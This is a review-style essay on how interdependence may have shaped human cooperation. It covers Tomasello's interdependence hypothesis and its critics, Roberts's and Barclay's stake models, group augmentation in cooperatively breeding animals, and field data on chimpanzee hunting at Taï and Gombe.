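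According to the interdependence hypothesis, humans came to rely on shared intentionality, the ability to form goals and attend to things together, with each party knowing that the other is doing so. When an adult partner stops in the middle of a joint activity, 18-month-olds try to bring her back, but human-raised chimpanzees do not. Somewhat older children who have already received their own reward keep working until their partner gets one too. Three-year-olds who want to leave a joint activity tend to announce it in some way. Children forced to swap roles also know what to do from watching their partner, whereas chimpanzees seemingly do not.

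Kristen Hawkes, an anthropologist, doubts that the Stag Hunt describes early foraging. In a comment published with the paper, she points out that when a chimpanzee leaves a fig tree to join a hunt, "the figs don't run away". The marrow and skull contents that were usually all a scavenger could get from an abandoned carcass don't run away either. Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees, makes a similar objection about their hunts. Tomasello and colleagues reply that the Stag Hunt is a metaphor and that the hare may stand for energy, safety, or time for mating or rest. They add that the stag need not be prey either, since several people can defend a carcass far better than one.

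This makes the model fit more cases but weakens the explanation, because nearly every joint activity takes time and energy, including the chimpanzee hunts that supposedly did not require communication. The account can explain why humans began to communicate only if giving up the hare was a substantial loss, and the reply does not identify such a hare.

A valuable hare is also somewhat at odds with obligate dependence. If hares are worth only 1, too little to live on, the 75 percent threshold drops to 25 percent. As solitary foraging gets worse, people have more reason to keep their partners alive but less reason to check on them before setting out. Both pressures could have operated, perhaps at different times or with different foods, but greater dependence does not necessarily strengthen both.

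### Helping outside the joint task

Children help people even when they share no task with them. Tomasello and colleagues cite experiments in which infants as young as 14 months fetched objects that adults could not reach and opened doors for them. But *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reports that chimpanzees also perform basic forms of helping, so some readiness to help probably existed before any obligate joint foraging. This leaves open why humans help so much more often and in so many more ways than chimpanzees do, for example by pointing out something that another person is looking for.

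Young children, but not chimpanzees, help more readily during a joint activity than outside one. This fits the idea that human helping has a special connection with collaboration. The later step, from helping a present partner to helping possible future ones, has less support. Infants help strangers, but this does not show that the behaviour evolved because people once needed strangers as partners. Kin selection or shared child care might also have produced it.

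### Free riders

According to Tomasello and colleagues, free riding was not much of a problem in the earliest foraging parties. If a job needed all two or three members of a party, anyone who hung back would go hungry with the rest. Free riding becomes attractive only when a party has more people than the job needs, and by then people with a bad reputation would have risked being passed over as partners. Chimpanzees may not differ from humans in their concern for reputation as much as the 2012 paper implies. It says that such concern has never been observed in other great apes, but a later study, *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, reports that chimpanzees compete in generosity.

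Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who agrees with the core of the hypothesis, thinks free riding must have been a problem from the start. His comment on the paper gives the example of people driving a leopard from its kill. Even if the party needs everyone, each person would rather not stand closest to the leopard. A party with nobody to spare is also fragile, because one mistake or loss of nerve ruins the hunt. Extra hunters make success more reliable, but they also make it possible to slack. Humans would therefore have needed sanctions early on, and sanctions are risky, since a person excluded from the party may become an enemy.

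Tomasello and colleagues answer only that, at an early stage, the benefits of cooperation would have largely kept the free-rider problem in the background. This does not resolve the leopard case, because a person can want the hunt to succeed and still want somebody else to take the risk. Even complete dependence on the result does not remove the conflict over who does what.

Sterelny also argues that foraging evolved together with other forms of cooperation, including shared child care and the exchange of information. Tomasello and colleagues accept this. The two sides disagree more about the second step. Sterelny dates symbolic markers of group membership to perhaps 75,000 years ago, but thinks groups became large enough for dealings with strangers to matter only when farming began. If so, large groups cannot have caused people's attachment to their group. Tomasello and colleagues reply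 that group size grew substantially between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago, according to estimates from brain proportions. These estimates are indirect, because they assume that the relationship between brain and group size in living primates also held for extinct humans.

### Infants are sociable before they can forage

Hawkes also objects that human infants seek joint activity and shared attention long before they can hunt or gather, which she takes as a sign that sociability first evolved to solve a problem of infancy. She follows the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, whose cooperative breeding hypothesis starts from the fact that human mothers rely on others to help raise their children. With this help, a mother can have another baby before the last one can feed itself. Her infants must then compete for her attention and win over other carers, so those who are good at engaging adults are more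 likely to survive.

The first reply, in 2012, was that marmosets and tamarins also raise their young cooperatively, but their cooperation consists mostly of carrying infants, keeping watch and providing food, which requires little simultaneous coordination. Shared child care alone therefore seems unlikely to explain joint goals, exchangeable roles and language. The reply to the point about the early start was that many traits useful to adults begin to develop in childhood.

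Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera later judged that second part inadequate, because children develop these skills many years before they would need them as foragers. Their revised account combines the two hypotheses. Skills that helped infants win care "migrated up" to later ages, where they were useful for working with peers and then for foraging. Skills that helped adults forage "migrated down" to earlier ages, because children who acquired them sooner got more practice. Cooperative breeding and joint foraging also supported each other, since a mother with help could forage more productively and share the food with her helpers. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera cite an estimate that cooperative breeding began in the human lineage about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, close to their date for the start of joint foraging.

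Their evidence is that infants share attention more readily with adults than with other infants, as one would expect if the skill evolved to win adult care. But adults are also easier partners because they follow an infant's gaze and respond to it, so the same pattern might appear even if the skill did not evolve for that reason. The combined account explains more than either hypothesis alone, but it is harder to test because it lets skills migrate up or down in age, and so can accommodate a skill that appears at almost any age. It also makes joint foraging one source of human prosociality among others, since a mother and the person minding her baby depend on each other without doing anything together.

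### Was joint foraging ever obligate?

Showing that joint foraging was obligate would require evidence that people could not have got enough food to live on by foraging alone. The archaeological evidence that Tomasello and colleagues cite is much less direct. People were bringing large prey back to a home base at some time between 400,000 and 200,000 years ago. They hunted prime-aged deer and animals of the cattle and antelope family during the Middle Pleistocene, and this was well established by the Late Pleistocene, which began roughly 130,000 years ago. These finds are good evidence that people ate big game and carried it home, but butchered bones are not enough to establish how many hunters took part or what else a lone forager could have eaten.

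Living foragers provide mixed evidence. Ache hunters in Paraguay lend their companions weapons, repair them, clear trails and carry each other's children, and the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia hunt in a way that resembles the Stag Hunt. But Hawkes points to people in the arid African tropics who hunt big game alone, and Tomasello and colleagues describe much present-day foraging as only loosely collaborative. They attribute this to projectile weapons, which spread within the past 40,000 years and let one person kill from a safe distance animals that had previously taken a group to kill. Hawkes grants that bows and arrows probably change the payoffs but thinks that living foragers can still tell us about earlier hunting and scavenging. If the weapons did make the difference, neither solitary nor group hunting today can show whether joint foraging was once obligate. Tomasello and colleagues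 call their account speculative and the record of human prehistory "far from definitive".

The case that people depended on one another for food is stronger than the case that they had to obtain it together. Foragers almost always bring large packages of food back to camp and share them with people who took no part in getting them, and most children are well into their teens before they produce as much as they eat. Sterelny adds that people who search separately find more than a band that searches together, and that pooling what they find protects each of them against a run of bad luck. A hunter who kills an antelope alone may therefore still be unable to live without the others, because they feed him and his children when he comes home with nothing. This gives him a stake in their survival, but it does not explain why humans became so good at acting together. The hypothesis can explain that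 only if there were hunts that one person could not have managed.

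## Stake: when it pays to invest in a partner

A hunter who eats his companions' meat when his own luck is bad loses something if one of them dies, even if they never hunt together. His stake in a companion, s, is how much he gains for each unit of improvement in that companion's condition. If he gives help that costs him C and improves the companion's condition by B, he gets back sB. His net gain is sB − C, so helping pays when

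sB > C

In *Cooperating to show that you care*, Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) credit this condition to the biologist Gilbert Roberts, who published it in 2005.

Suppose s is 0.6, B is 3 and C is 1. The hunter gets back 1.8 for the 1 he gives up, so he is better off helping. Now suppose that if this companion died, the hunter would have an even chance of finding another just as useful. That halves his expected loss, so s falls to 0.3, his return falls to 0.9, and he is better off not helping. The companion still needs the help as much as before and would benefit from it as much.

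The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with s in place of r, and Barclay and colleagues regard it as an extension of that rule to non-genetic interests. But kin selection can favour help that leaves the helper worse off, whereas help that meets Roberts's condition improves the helper's prospects and so counts as mutual benefit under West and colleagues' strict definition. Relatedness is also mutual and fixed at birth, while stake can be one-sided and can change. It shrinks when someone is about to leave the group and grows when a companion becomes a better hunter. Between rivals it can be negative, since each may gain from the other's misfortune.

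### Where the return comes from

An animal that rests in the shade of a tree has a stake in the tree. The tree grows its leaves for itself, but the animal still benefits from protecting the tree. Barclay (2025) uses this example in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* to show that helping can benefit the helper even if the recipient doesn't notice or respond.

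Biologists have discovered the principle several times and given it at least half a dozen names, so it is easily confused with its neighbours. Bergmüller, Johnstone and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating cooperative breeding into theoretical concepts of cooperation*, separate the main ones by asking whether anyone pays a cost to benefit another, and what comes back:

| | Does the actor pay to benefit another? | What does the actor get back? | Example |
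|---|---|---|---|
| By-product mutualism | No | A side effect of what the other does for itself | Two golden jackals catch more when they hunt the same prey |
| Pseudo-reciprocity | Yes | A side effect of what the recipient does for itself | Ants tend a fungus and later eat some of it |
| Reciprocity | Yes | Help that costs the recipient something | Impalas take turns grooming each other |

Stake is the size of one party's interest in another, and any of these relationships can create it. The tree's shade is a by-product benefit that gives the animal a stake in the tree. If the animal then gives something up to protect the tree, that is pseudo-reciprocity. Unlike a reciprocator, the animal runs no risk that its partner will cheat, because the tree only has to keep growing.

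### The welfare trade-off ratio

People don't multiply s by B before helping a friend, so psychologists need a mental counterpart to stake. They use the welfare trade-off ratio, which is how much a person values another's welfare relative to their own. A woman who values a friend's welfare half as much as her own has a ratio of 0.5 towards him, and she helps whenever he gains more than twice what she gives up.

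This ratio is the same kind of weight as the w that removed the dilemma from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stake theory adds that the weight comes from the stake. People should feel more warmth and concern for those on whom their fitness depends, so the ratio should follow the stake, although Barclay and colleagues expect it to do so imperfectly. They cite reviews which found that the ratio predicts willingness to cooperate, and that people estimate someone's ratio towards them from how much that person has given up to help. Anger may be partly a way of making someone raise their ratio.

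Each person has many such ratios, perhaps a high one for a spouse, a lower one for a colleague and a negative one for a competitor. Social value orientation, by contrast, is the weight someone gives to other people in general. Stake theory alone therefore predicts concern that varies from partner to partner, and it does not explain kindness to a stranger whom the helper will never need. Explaining general prosociality requires a further assumption, for example that in the past almost anyone might have become useful, or that the mind tracks stakes too crudely to exclude strangers.

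### Group augmentation

In some cooperatively breeding birds, fish and mammals, adults delay breeding to help raise others' young. Kin selection is the obvious explanation when helpers are related to the breeders, as most are, but some helpers are unrelated. Unrelated pied kingfishers, for example, offer help to several breeding pairs, which accept it only when food is scarce.

Group augmentation is one explanation for why animals help raise unrelated young. If animals survive or breed better in larger groups, each has a stake in raising new members, whoever their parents are. *The evolution of cooperative breeding through group augmentation* (Kokko, Johnstone and Clutton-Brock, 2001) tests this logic with a model in which only the top-ranking animal breeds and the others move up when it dies. A subordinate can help the breeder produce more young, which makes it more likely that some will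 stay in the group, but helping lowers the subordinate's own chance of surviving to inherit the top position. The paper then looks for a level of help at which no individual could gain by helping more or less.

Unrelated subordinates in the model also helped, and they gave almost as much as related ones if enough help sharply raised the chance of gaining recruits. Kin selection and group augmentation also reinforced each other. Related subordinates gave up about 10 percent of their chance of survival when all the young dispersed, and 20 percent or more when help strongly increased recruitment.

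The benefit of a recruit is passive if its presence is enough, for instance because a predator has more animals to choose from, and active if the recruit is useful only when it later helps in turn. Bergmüller and colleagues classed passive augmentation as by-product mutualism, on the grounds that nobody invests in anyone. Kokko (2007), in *Cooperative behaviour and cooperative breeding*, replied that the helper does invest, and sometimes dies as a result, and that "passive" describes only what the recruit has to do afterwards. In her usage, the helper invests in both forms, and stake explains why.

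The two forms differ in how helping can start. With passive benefits, a first helper can gain from a larger group even if the recruits never help. With active benefits alone, a population in which nobody helps is stable, because a lone helper raises young that will not help it. Some helping must therefore exist before more can evolve, and kin selection may produce that initial helping. Once helping is common, differences in relatedness may matter very little.

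A larger passive benefit does not always produce more help, however. If extra members improve everyone's survival, a larger benefit tends to favour more help. If they automatically raise the breeder's output, subordinates can get the recruits they need with less effort. Group augmentation also predicts that help should come mainly from the sex that stays in the group and should go mainly to young of that sex, since the others will leave and take the benefit with them. (Kingma (2014) notes an exception, in which a helper and its recruits leave together and breed elsewhere.)

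In the model, how well a subordinate could do by leaving determined whether it stayed, but not how much it helped if it did. If the benefits of a large group were great enough, subordinates stayed and helped even when they were certain to get a breeding place elsewhere. Facultative interdependence can therefore support help that requires sacrifice, provided the group is worth more than the alternative.

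### Testing it in the field

Helpers that stay at home usually live with both relatives and future companions, so it is hard to tell which they are investing in. A good test has to show both that help produces recruits and that the helper benefits from having them.

*Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird*, a long-term study, reports that a male fledgling's chance of joining the local population rose from 16 percent with no helpers to 43 percent with four. Earlier analyses found no benefit to the helpers' own survival or breeding. Helpers outlived non-helpers, but only because the birds that helped were in good condition. When researchers allowed for condition, helping reduced survival. Because these birds hold no territories, a helper cannot inherit one, and it seems to gain only through its relatives.

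A more direct challenge comes from a bird that rarely breeds without help and seldom succeeds when it does. Browning, Patrick and colleagues (2012) studied it in *Kin selection, not group augmentation, predicts helping* because the direct benefits of group size should be easiest to find in such a species. Relatedness predicted who helped, but group augmentation did not. So even where breeders rarely breed successfully without helpers, helping may depend on kinship rather than on the helpers' stake in a larger group.

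Evidence from other species is mixed. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* describes groups in which birds born there mainly helped kin, while immigrants exchanged help with both kin and non-kin. Of 47 pairs in which an immigrant male swapped help with another immigrant, only 15 were close relatives. This supports the idea that helpers benefit directly, though more through reciprocity than through group size. *Age‐ and sex‐dependent variation in relatedness corresponds to reproductive skew* reports that in the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus savoryi*, about 17 percent of the members of 43 groups were unrelated immigrants, and helpers' relatedness to the breeders fell as the helpers grew older. Kin selection can therefore explain less of the help that older fish give. In a related cichlid, larger groups were more stable from year to year, as passive augmentation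 requires, but there is also evidence that subordinates help to avoid punishment or eviction.

Simulations can separate the effects of kinship and group size on helping, which field workers find mixed together. *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* models groups in which larger size improves survival and helpers may be related to those they help. One version of the model removes the effect of kinship by moving young subordinates into other groups, so that they help non-relatives. Another keeps the families and removes the survival benefit of living in a group. Researchers can't separate the two effects as cleanly in wild birds, so the field evidence for group augmentation remains much weaker than the theoretical case for it.

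### Letting someone else pay

Stake leaves a free-rider problem. If two hunters depend equally on a third, both benefit when either of them saves him, and each would prefer the other to pay. With the numbers used earlier, a hunter who saves the companion gains 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and one who watches somebody else do it gains 1.8. If q is the probability that somebody else will step in, the hunter's help makes a difference only with probability 1 − q, so it pays when

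(1 − q)sB > C

Here that means q must be below about 44 percent. A hunter therefore has less reason to help a companion when someone else is likely to do it, just as he has less reason when he could probably replace the companion. He still does better to act if he is sure that nobody else will. But in a large band where each hunter expects another to act, the companion may die even though everyone had a stake in him.

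Kokko and colleagues answer a version of this objection, in which a subordinate skimps on help and later inherits the recruits that others raised. Their answer depends on survival falling ever more steeply as an animal helps more. In one of their examples, cutting help from 0.9 to 0.6 (on a scale where 1 is fatal) raises the animal's chance of survival by more than 50 percentage points. Cutting it from 0.6 to 0.3 adds about 12 points, and cutting it from 0.3 to zero adds less than one. An animal that has already cut back thus gains little by cutting further, and it risks inheriting a smaller group. The others may work harder to compensate, as white-winged choughs and meerkats do in small groups, but Kokko and colleagues do not expect them to make up the whole shortfall.

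This works when each helper has a noticeable effect on recruitment. The modelled groups had at most three members, and a single animal's effort would presumably matter less in a group of twenty. The reply also does not apply to a rescue that needs only one volunteer.

### Helping when nobody is watching

Reciprocity usually requires that someone notice the help, but Barclay (2020) argues in *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner* that it can also motivate help that no one ever learns about. Two people who exchange favours each have an interest in the other's survival, because a partner who dies can't return any more favours.

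Suppose that in each round a partner gives help worth b and receives help that costs the giver c, and that after each round there is a probability w of another. The relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average and is worth b − c in each. If the partner is about to die or go bankrupt, and a one-off payment of a would certainly save the relationship, it is worth paying when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > a

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.5, the relationship is worth 2 per round over an expected two rounds, or 4 in total. A secret rescue is worthwhile for the rescuer if he gives up less than 4 to make it. The rescue is separate from the exchange of favours, and the partner never has to return it. He only has to carry on with the relationship, which he would want to do anyway.

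Pleasant and Barclay tested this in experiments described in Barclay's 2025 paper. People played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and between rounds one player could anonymously help the other. They were more willing to help a cooperative partner when doing so would keep that partner in the experiment than when it would only add to the partner's earnings. The difference disappeared if the recipient was a defector or someone they did not play with. Players were therefore responding to the partner's future value to them, beyond any general liking for cooperative people. Barclay suggests that this principle could also explain why friends stop keeping track of favors and come to care deeply about each other. The experiments do not establish that, since a player can protect a profitable partner without caring about him.

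### Partners who can be replaced

Banks prefer to lend to people who are likely to repay, and someone in serious trouble is a poor prospect. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides pointed out in 1996 that friendship should have the same problem, which they called the banker's paradox. People need help most when they are least able to return it, so a calculating friend would abandon them then.

One reason to invest in a partner is that they are hard to replace. If a man is the only one in camp who can set a broken bone, the others lose a great deal by letting him die, however long he has been ill. In a laboratory experiment, Pleasant and Barclay found that players were less willing to save their partner when a good alternative was waiting than when there was only a bad one or none. So even obligate interdependence may create little stake in any particular person if there are plenty of others to work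 with.

Partner choice thus has a drawback, since the freedom to leave a bad partner is also the freedom to let a good one die. Barclay's 2025 model puts this effect together with the better-known one, that people behave well in order to keep partners and attract new ones. A third party is available, and with probability f an individual who loses a partner can carry on with the third party instead. Help costs a and raises the partner's chance of remaining available by Δw. When nobody sees the help, it pays if

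(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

The last factor is the value of the relationship, and Δw is the improvement in the partner's prospects. The factor 1 − f reduces the stake, just as the even chance of a replacement reduced the hunter's stake. At f = 1, no investment in the partner is worthwhile.

If the partner and the third party both see what happens, they may treat a refusal to help as a defection and stop cooperating, which they do with probability d. This table gives the highest cost worth paying when the relationship is worth 4, as before, and help raises the partner's chance of remaining from 0.5 to 0.75:

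| | No replacement (f = 0) | Replacement half the time (f = 0.5) | Certain replacement (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Others see, and a quarter of the time punish refusal (d = 0.25) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Others see, and half the time punish refusal (d = 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Others see, and always punish refusal (d = 1) | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Being seen increases help in every column. Easy replacement increases it only when others judge a refusal harshly enough, which here means more than half the time. When they do, the helper has a future with the onlooker to protect as well as one with the partner. The result can be a society in which people are generous in public and desert each other in private. (If an individual can keep both partners instead of swapping one for the other, there is even more reason to be seen helping.)

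*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) provides evidence on the public half. In the study, 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan played a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who can return a fair share or keep it. Players can punish those who keep it. Participants also said how easily people around them could form new relationships. In both countries, those who thought others could easily switch partners reciprocated more and punished less. The study also varied a cue about switching within the game. Participants noticed the cue, but their behaviour followed their beliefs about their real social world.

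That finding fits the model, but it is a correlation. People who trust others may both reciprocate more and see more opportunities for friendship. The finding also concerns how easily others can leave, whereas a person's stake in others depends on how easily that person can replace them. And the recipients in the game knew how they had been treated, so the result is not evidence on whether easy replacement makes people less helpful in secret. Pleasant and Barclay's experiments are better evidence on that question.

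### Help as a sign of stake

Knowing how large a stake someone has in you is useful, because a person who needs you is less likely to betray you. But people cannot observe each other's stakes directly, and anyone can claim to care. Barclay and colleagues propose that help that requires a sacrifice can show that the helper has a stake in the recipient, because the sacrifice is worth making only for someone who values the recipient.

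In the model, a sender first decides whether to give the receiver something. The receiver then decides whether to trust the sender, who either repays the trust or betrays it. Suppose both get 1 if the sender repays trust and 0 if the receiver withholds it. If the sender betrays trust, the sender gets 1.5 and the receiver gets −0.5. A sender with stake s in the receiver gets 1 + s from repaying and 1.5 − 0.5s from betraying, so repaying is better for the sender if s is above 1/3.

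Now suppose the gift is worth 2 to the receiver. A sender with a stake of 0.6 will give up as much as 2.8 to provide it, which is 1 from being trusted plus 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from the receiver's total gain of 3. A sender who cares nothing for the receiver and plans to betray will give up only 1.5. Among senders who would betray, those with a stake just below 1/3 will give up the most, almost 2. If the gift requires giving up slightly more than 2, nobody who would betray will send it, and the receiver can safely trust whoever does. Without the prospect of being trusted, the sender with a stake of 0.6 would give up only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the same gift. The wish to be trusted therefore leads people to give more help than their stake would justify, even when they give up more than the recipient gains.

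A gift can work as a signal even if it is useless, as flowers in courtship may be. But with the payoffs above, a useless gift is a poor way to detect a hostile sender, who gains from the harm that betrayal does and so will give up more for the chance to betray. The model also implies that signals will be rarer when dependence is very low or very high. Senders with little stake will not give up anything to signal, and a receiver with a large enough stake in the sender would trust them without proof.

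Barclay and colleagues had the Martu in mind, an Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women often travel in small parties to a cooking hearth, disperse for several hours to hunt small animals, and return to cook their catch. Each hunter divides her catch with her hunting partner, and then both share with everyone else until the portions are about equal. The best hunters give away the largest share of their catch and do not receive more meat in return.

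The women say they benefit through friendship and *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of living in a close, supportive group. A woman who has it can leave her children with a friend while she hunts, or count on finding firewood when she gets back. She can also expect her companions to stay. They give up almost nothing by staying, but it may matter a great deal to her if a larger group is safer. Generous hunters also tend to hunt with other generous hunters, but that would happen if women simply preferred partners who share, even if sharing revealed nothing about stake. It is more telling that a woman's reputation for generosity depends on the proportion of her catch that she gives away, not just the amount. A poor hunter who gives away most of a small catch has little to offer as a provider, but she has made a large sacrifice.

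## Cooperative hunting in chimpanzees, lions, wolves and hawks

If dependence on hunting partners made people helpful, it should have had a similar effect on other species that need hunting partners to get enough food. These animals should also help their partners outside the hunt, for example by feeding an injured one, and should do most for the partners whose loss would harm them most. The hypothesis predicts little extra help where an animal can hunt well enough alone or where meat only supplements its diet, because losing any one partner would then do it little harm.

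A test therefore has to establish both how well an animal would do alone and how it treats its partners when there is nothing to hunt. Field studies of hunting provide much more evidence on the first point than on the second. Chimpanzees are especially important to the argument because Tomasello and colleagues use them, along with other apes, to infer roughly what our last common ancestor was like.

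### Tall trees and short trees

Chimpanzees mostly hunt red colobus monkeys, which weigh about 8 to 13 kilograms as adults and can sit on branches too thin to hold a chimpanzee. To catch one, a hunter needs either a break in the canopy, where the monkey runs out of trees, or companions to cut off its escape. *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch, 2002) compares three sites where these conditions differ. In the Taï Forest in Côte d'Ivoire, the monkeys live 40 to 50 metres up and have many escape routes. At Gombe in Tanzania, the trees are only about 15 metres high and the monkeys have few escape routes. Hunters at Mahale, also in Tanzania, look for breaks in the canopy too.

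| Site | Hunts alone | Hunts in a group | Group hunts with complementary roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taï | 52 (16%) | 274 (84%) | 211 (77% of group hunts) |
| Gombe | 55 (64%) | 31 (36%) | 6 (19%) |
| Mahale | 14 (28%) | 37 (72%) | 0 |

A lone hunter at Gombe makes a catch in every second attempt, in less than four minutes, so companions can add little. Lone hunters at Taï take more than five times as long. Their prey is heavier, but not by enough to make up for the time. Taï hunters get the most meat when three to five of them work together. (The Gombe figures include a year of baboon hunts, so the comparison is not purely one of tall and short trees.)

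*Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* (Samuni, Preis and colleagues, 2018) reports 143 hunts by two other Taï groups between 2013 and 2015. Chimpanzees hunting alone succeeded in 16 percent of attempts, and those hunting together succeeded in 61 percent. The first figure is based on only about 20 hunts, about three of them successful, but the gap is large.

Hunting in a group made each chimpanzee only slightly more productive, but it let each one eat meat much more often. The group hunts had between three and four hunters on average and produced about 0.18 successful hunts per hunter, compared with 0.16 for a hunter alone. Among hunters who begged from whoever had made the catch, 97 percent got some meat, so a chimpanzee that joined a group could expect at least a little from about 60 percent of hunts. Joining a group was therefore worthwhile if small amounts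 of meat are valuable. Ian Gilby, who has studied hunting at Gombe and at Kanyawara in Uganda, thinks they are, because meat contains concentrated micronutrients that are useful to an animal living mainly on plants.

Chimpanzees at Taï usually fail when they hunt alone, so they need partners to get meat regularly. But Boesch notes that an individual can survive without meat, so chimpanzee hunting is facultative in the sense used here, even at Taï. *Chimpanzee vertebrate consumption*, a comparison of savanna and forest populations, adds that hunting may be more frequent in seasons when other food is abundant, whereas one would expect the opposite if meat made up for a shortage. Human foragers depend on meat far more. According to *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, hunting and fishing provide over half of the daily energy across foraging societies.

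### Roles, or each for himself

Boesch distinguishes four roles in hunts at Taï. A driver follows the monkeys and keeps them moving in one direction without trying to catch up. A blocker climbs a tree to close off an escape route, and a chaser pursues a monkey at speed. An ambusher hides in a tree the monkeys have not yet reached and rushes out when they arrive. Boesch calls a hunt collaborative when hunters take different but complementary roles, and he thinks this requires each hunter to consider what the others are doing.

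Over 248 hunts, Boesch recorded 1,402 moves by 13 males. All the males played all four roles, so none specialised rigidly. Driving made up 40 percent of moves and ambushing 21 percent, and older males ambushed far more often than young ones. Males start to hunt in earnest at about age ten and need some 20 years of practice to perform the harder roles reliably. They seem to learn to predict the monkeys very well, since hunters chose a wrong tree in only 4 of the 262 moves that depended on prediction. A few times, one of the two oldest males also appeared to anticipate how another hunter's next move would redirect the monkeys. These cases are the best evidence of planning around a partner, though Boesch suspects that observers missed some in the foliage.

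Gilby doubts that any of this requires a common plan. In his comment on the 2012 paper by Tomasello and colleagues, he argues that group hunting may be by-product mutualism, in which each male hunts for himself and has a better chance when others are hunting too. Tomasello and colleagues interpret the Taï roles similarly. A blocker may go where he is most likely to catch a monkey fleeing from another hunter, and this happens to close the escape route. He has to watch the other hunters to do this well, but he doesn't have to share a goal with them.

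The frequent switching between roles fits this interpretation, though members of a real team might also switch as a chase develops. Drivers are harder to explain because, in Boesch's description, they are not trying to catch anything. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee that starts a chase may have learned that a group kill often follows and that he will get some of the meat. Even this selfish reason to drive would depend on how the group divides the catch. Samuni and colleagues did not record roles, so their later observations do not help settle this dispute.

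### Who eats

Boesch timed how long each animal ate after a successful hunt:

| What the animal did | Average minutes spent eating |
|---|---|
| Caught the monkey | 58.6 |
| Ambushed, anticipating another hunter's effect on the monkeys | 54.3 |
| Ambushed, climbing before the monkeys arrived | 44.8 |
| Ambushed, waiting at the foot of the tree until they arrived | 27.3 |
| Drove or chased | 24.2 |
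| Watched | 27.8 |

He concludes that the group rewards the contributions that matter most, so animals gain nothing by cheating. The top of the table supports this, but drivers and chasers, at the bottom, made about two-thirds of the hunting moves and ate for slightly less time than animals that had only watched. If the group does reward hunters, it rewards skill and luck more than effort, and a young male who can only drive would eat about as well if he stayed on the ground and watched.

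Tomasello and colleagues think that a chimpanzee's share of meat depends on being near the kill at the right moment. In their summary of Boesch's earlier figures, 83 percent of Taï bystanders got some meat, and bystanders did better than animals that arrived late. An experiment with captive chimpanzees in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* (John, Duguid and colleagues, 2019) supports this view. Nearness to the food predicted how much bystanders got, and having cooperated made no difference. Boesch replies that a successful hunter at Taï usually gives a call that draws in almost every chimpanzee within earshot, and that the chimpanzees eat very little until the excitement has died down, so those that start out close should have little advantage.

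Samuni and colleagues' observations at Taï favour Boesch on this point. Hunters are often scattered over some 50 metres in different trees, while bystanders follow from the ground and often reach the catch sooner. Yet 97 percent of hunters who begged received meat, compared with 70 percent of bystanders who begged. Hunters did not beg for longer or harass the meat's owner more often than bystanders did, and dominance rank made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that taking part in a hunt improves a chimpanzee's chance of a share at Taï. The percentages cover only whether an animal got any meat, so drivers may still get little.

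At Gombe, bystanders get at least as much meat as hunters. The difference between the sites suggests that chimpanzees share meat according to who took part in the hunt where they need one another to make the catch, but two sites are too few to establish a pattern.

A troop of baboons at Gilgil in Kenya, which Boesch also describes, shows what can happen when meat is divided badly. While the top-ranking male was the main hunter, the troop hunted regularly and the others made do with scraps. After he lost his rank, the new top male stole everything he caught. The former top male stopped hunting, and the rest of the troop soon stopped too. The baboons could stop because they had other food. An animal that had to hunt to live might have had to tolerate the theft or find other partners.

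Sharing meat with bystanders is the chimpanzee behavior that comes closest to what stakeholder theory predicts. Older animals got meat more often, and Samuni and colleagues suggest that hunters may give some to bystanders who are good hunters to keep them interested in future hunts, which would be an investment in useful partners. The researchers did not test this idea, however, and older animals may simply be better at begging. More animals also received meat when fruit was scarce, perhaps because meat owners were more willing to share or because everyone else was hungrier.

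### Getting a hunt started

Because so many bystanders eat, chimpanzees have an incentive to let others hunt. With the Taï figures, a bystander who begs can expect some meat from about 43 percent of group hunts (0.61 × 0.70), while a lone hunter can expect meat from only 16 percent of hunts. But bystanders can eat only if other chimpanzees climb the tree and hunt.

Chimpanzees are more likely to hunt when more males are present. The review *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that fewer than 5 percent of encounters with monkeys lead to a hunt when two males are present, compared with about 40 percent when there are ten. Harvard Gazette's *Chimpanzees have top guns on hunts* (2008), which describes work by Gilby and his colleagues, reports that a male's chance of getting meat and his readiness to hunt both rose with the number of hunters, but only up to a point. In large parties,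 hunters and non-hunters were equally likely to get meat, and adding more animals no longer made a male more likely to join.

Some male chimpanzees seem to make group hunts more likely by going first. Gilby, Machanda and colleagues (2015), in *'Impact hunters' catalyse cooperative hunting in two wild chimpanzee communities*, used 70 years of combined records from three communities to identify five "impact hunters", males who hunted unusually often for their age. Group hunts were more likely when one of them was present, and they went first more often than expected by chance. Going first breaks up the monkeys' defences, which makes it safer and more rewarding for others to follow. Hunting declined in one community after an impact hunter died, and in another after one stopped hunting often. Both declines fit this explanation, but they are only two events, and other things may have changed at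 the same time.

An impact hunter need not care whether his companions eat. Tomasello and colleagues compare the start of a hunt to the Snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. Each wants the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The chimpanzee that starts a chase at Taï is not the one most likely to catch the monkey, so each has a reason to hang back. The hunt still begins if one of them would rather have a small share than none. Most often a youngster starts it, perhaps because the young are impatient or have not yet learned that going first is a disadvantage.

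### Searching and calling

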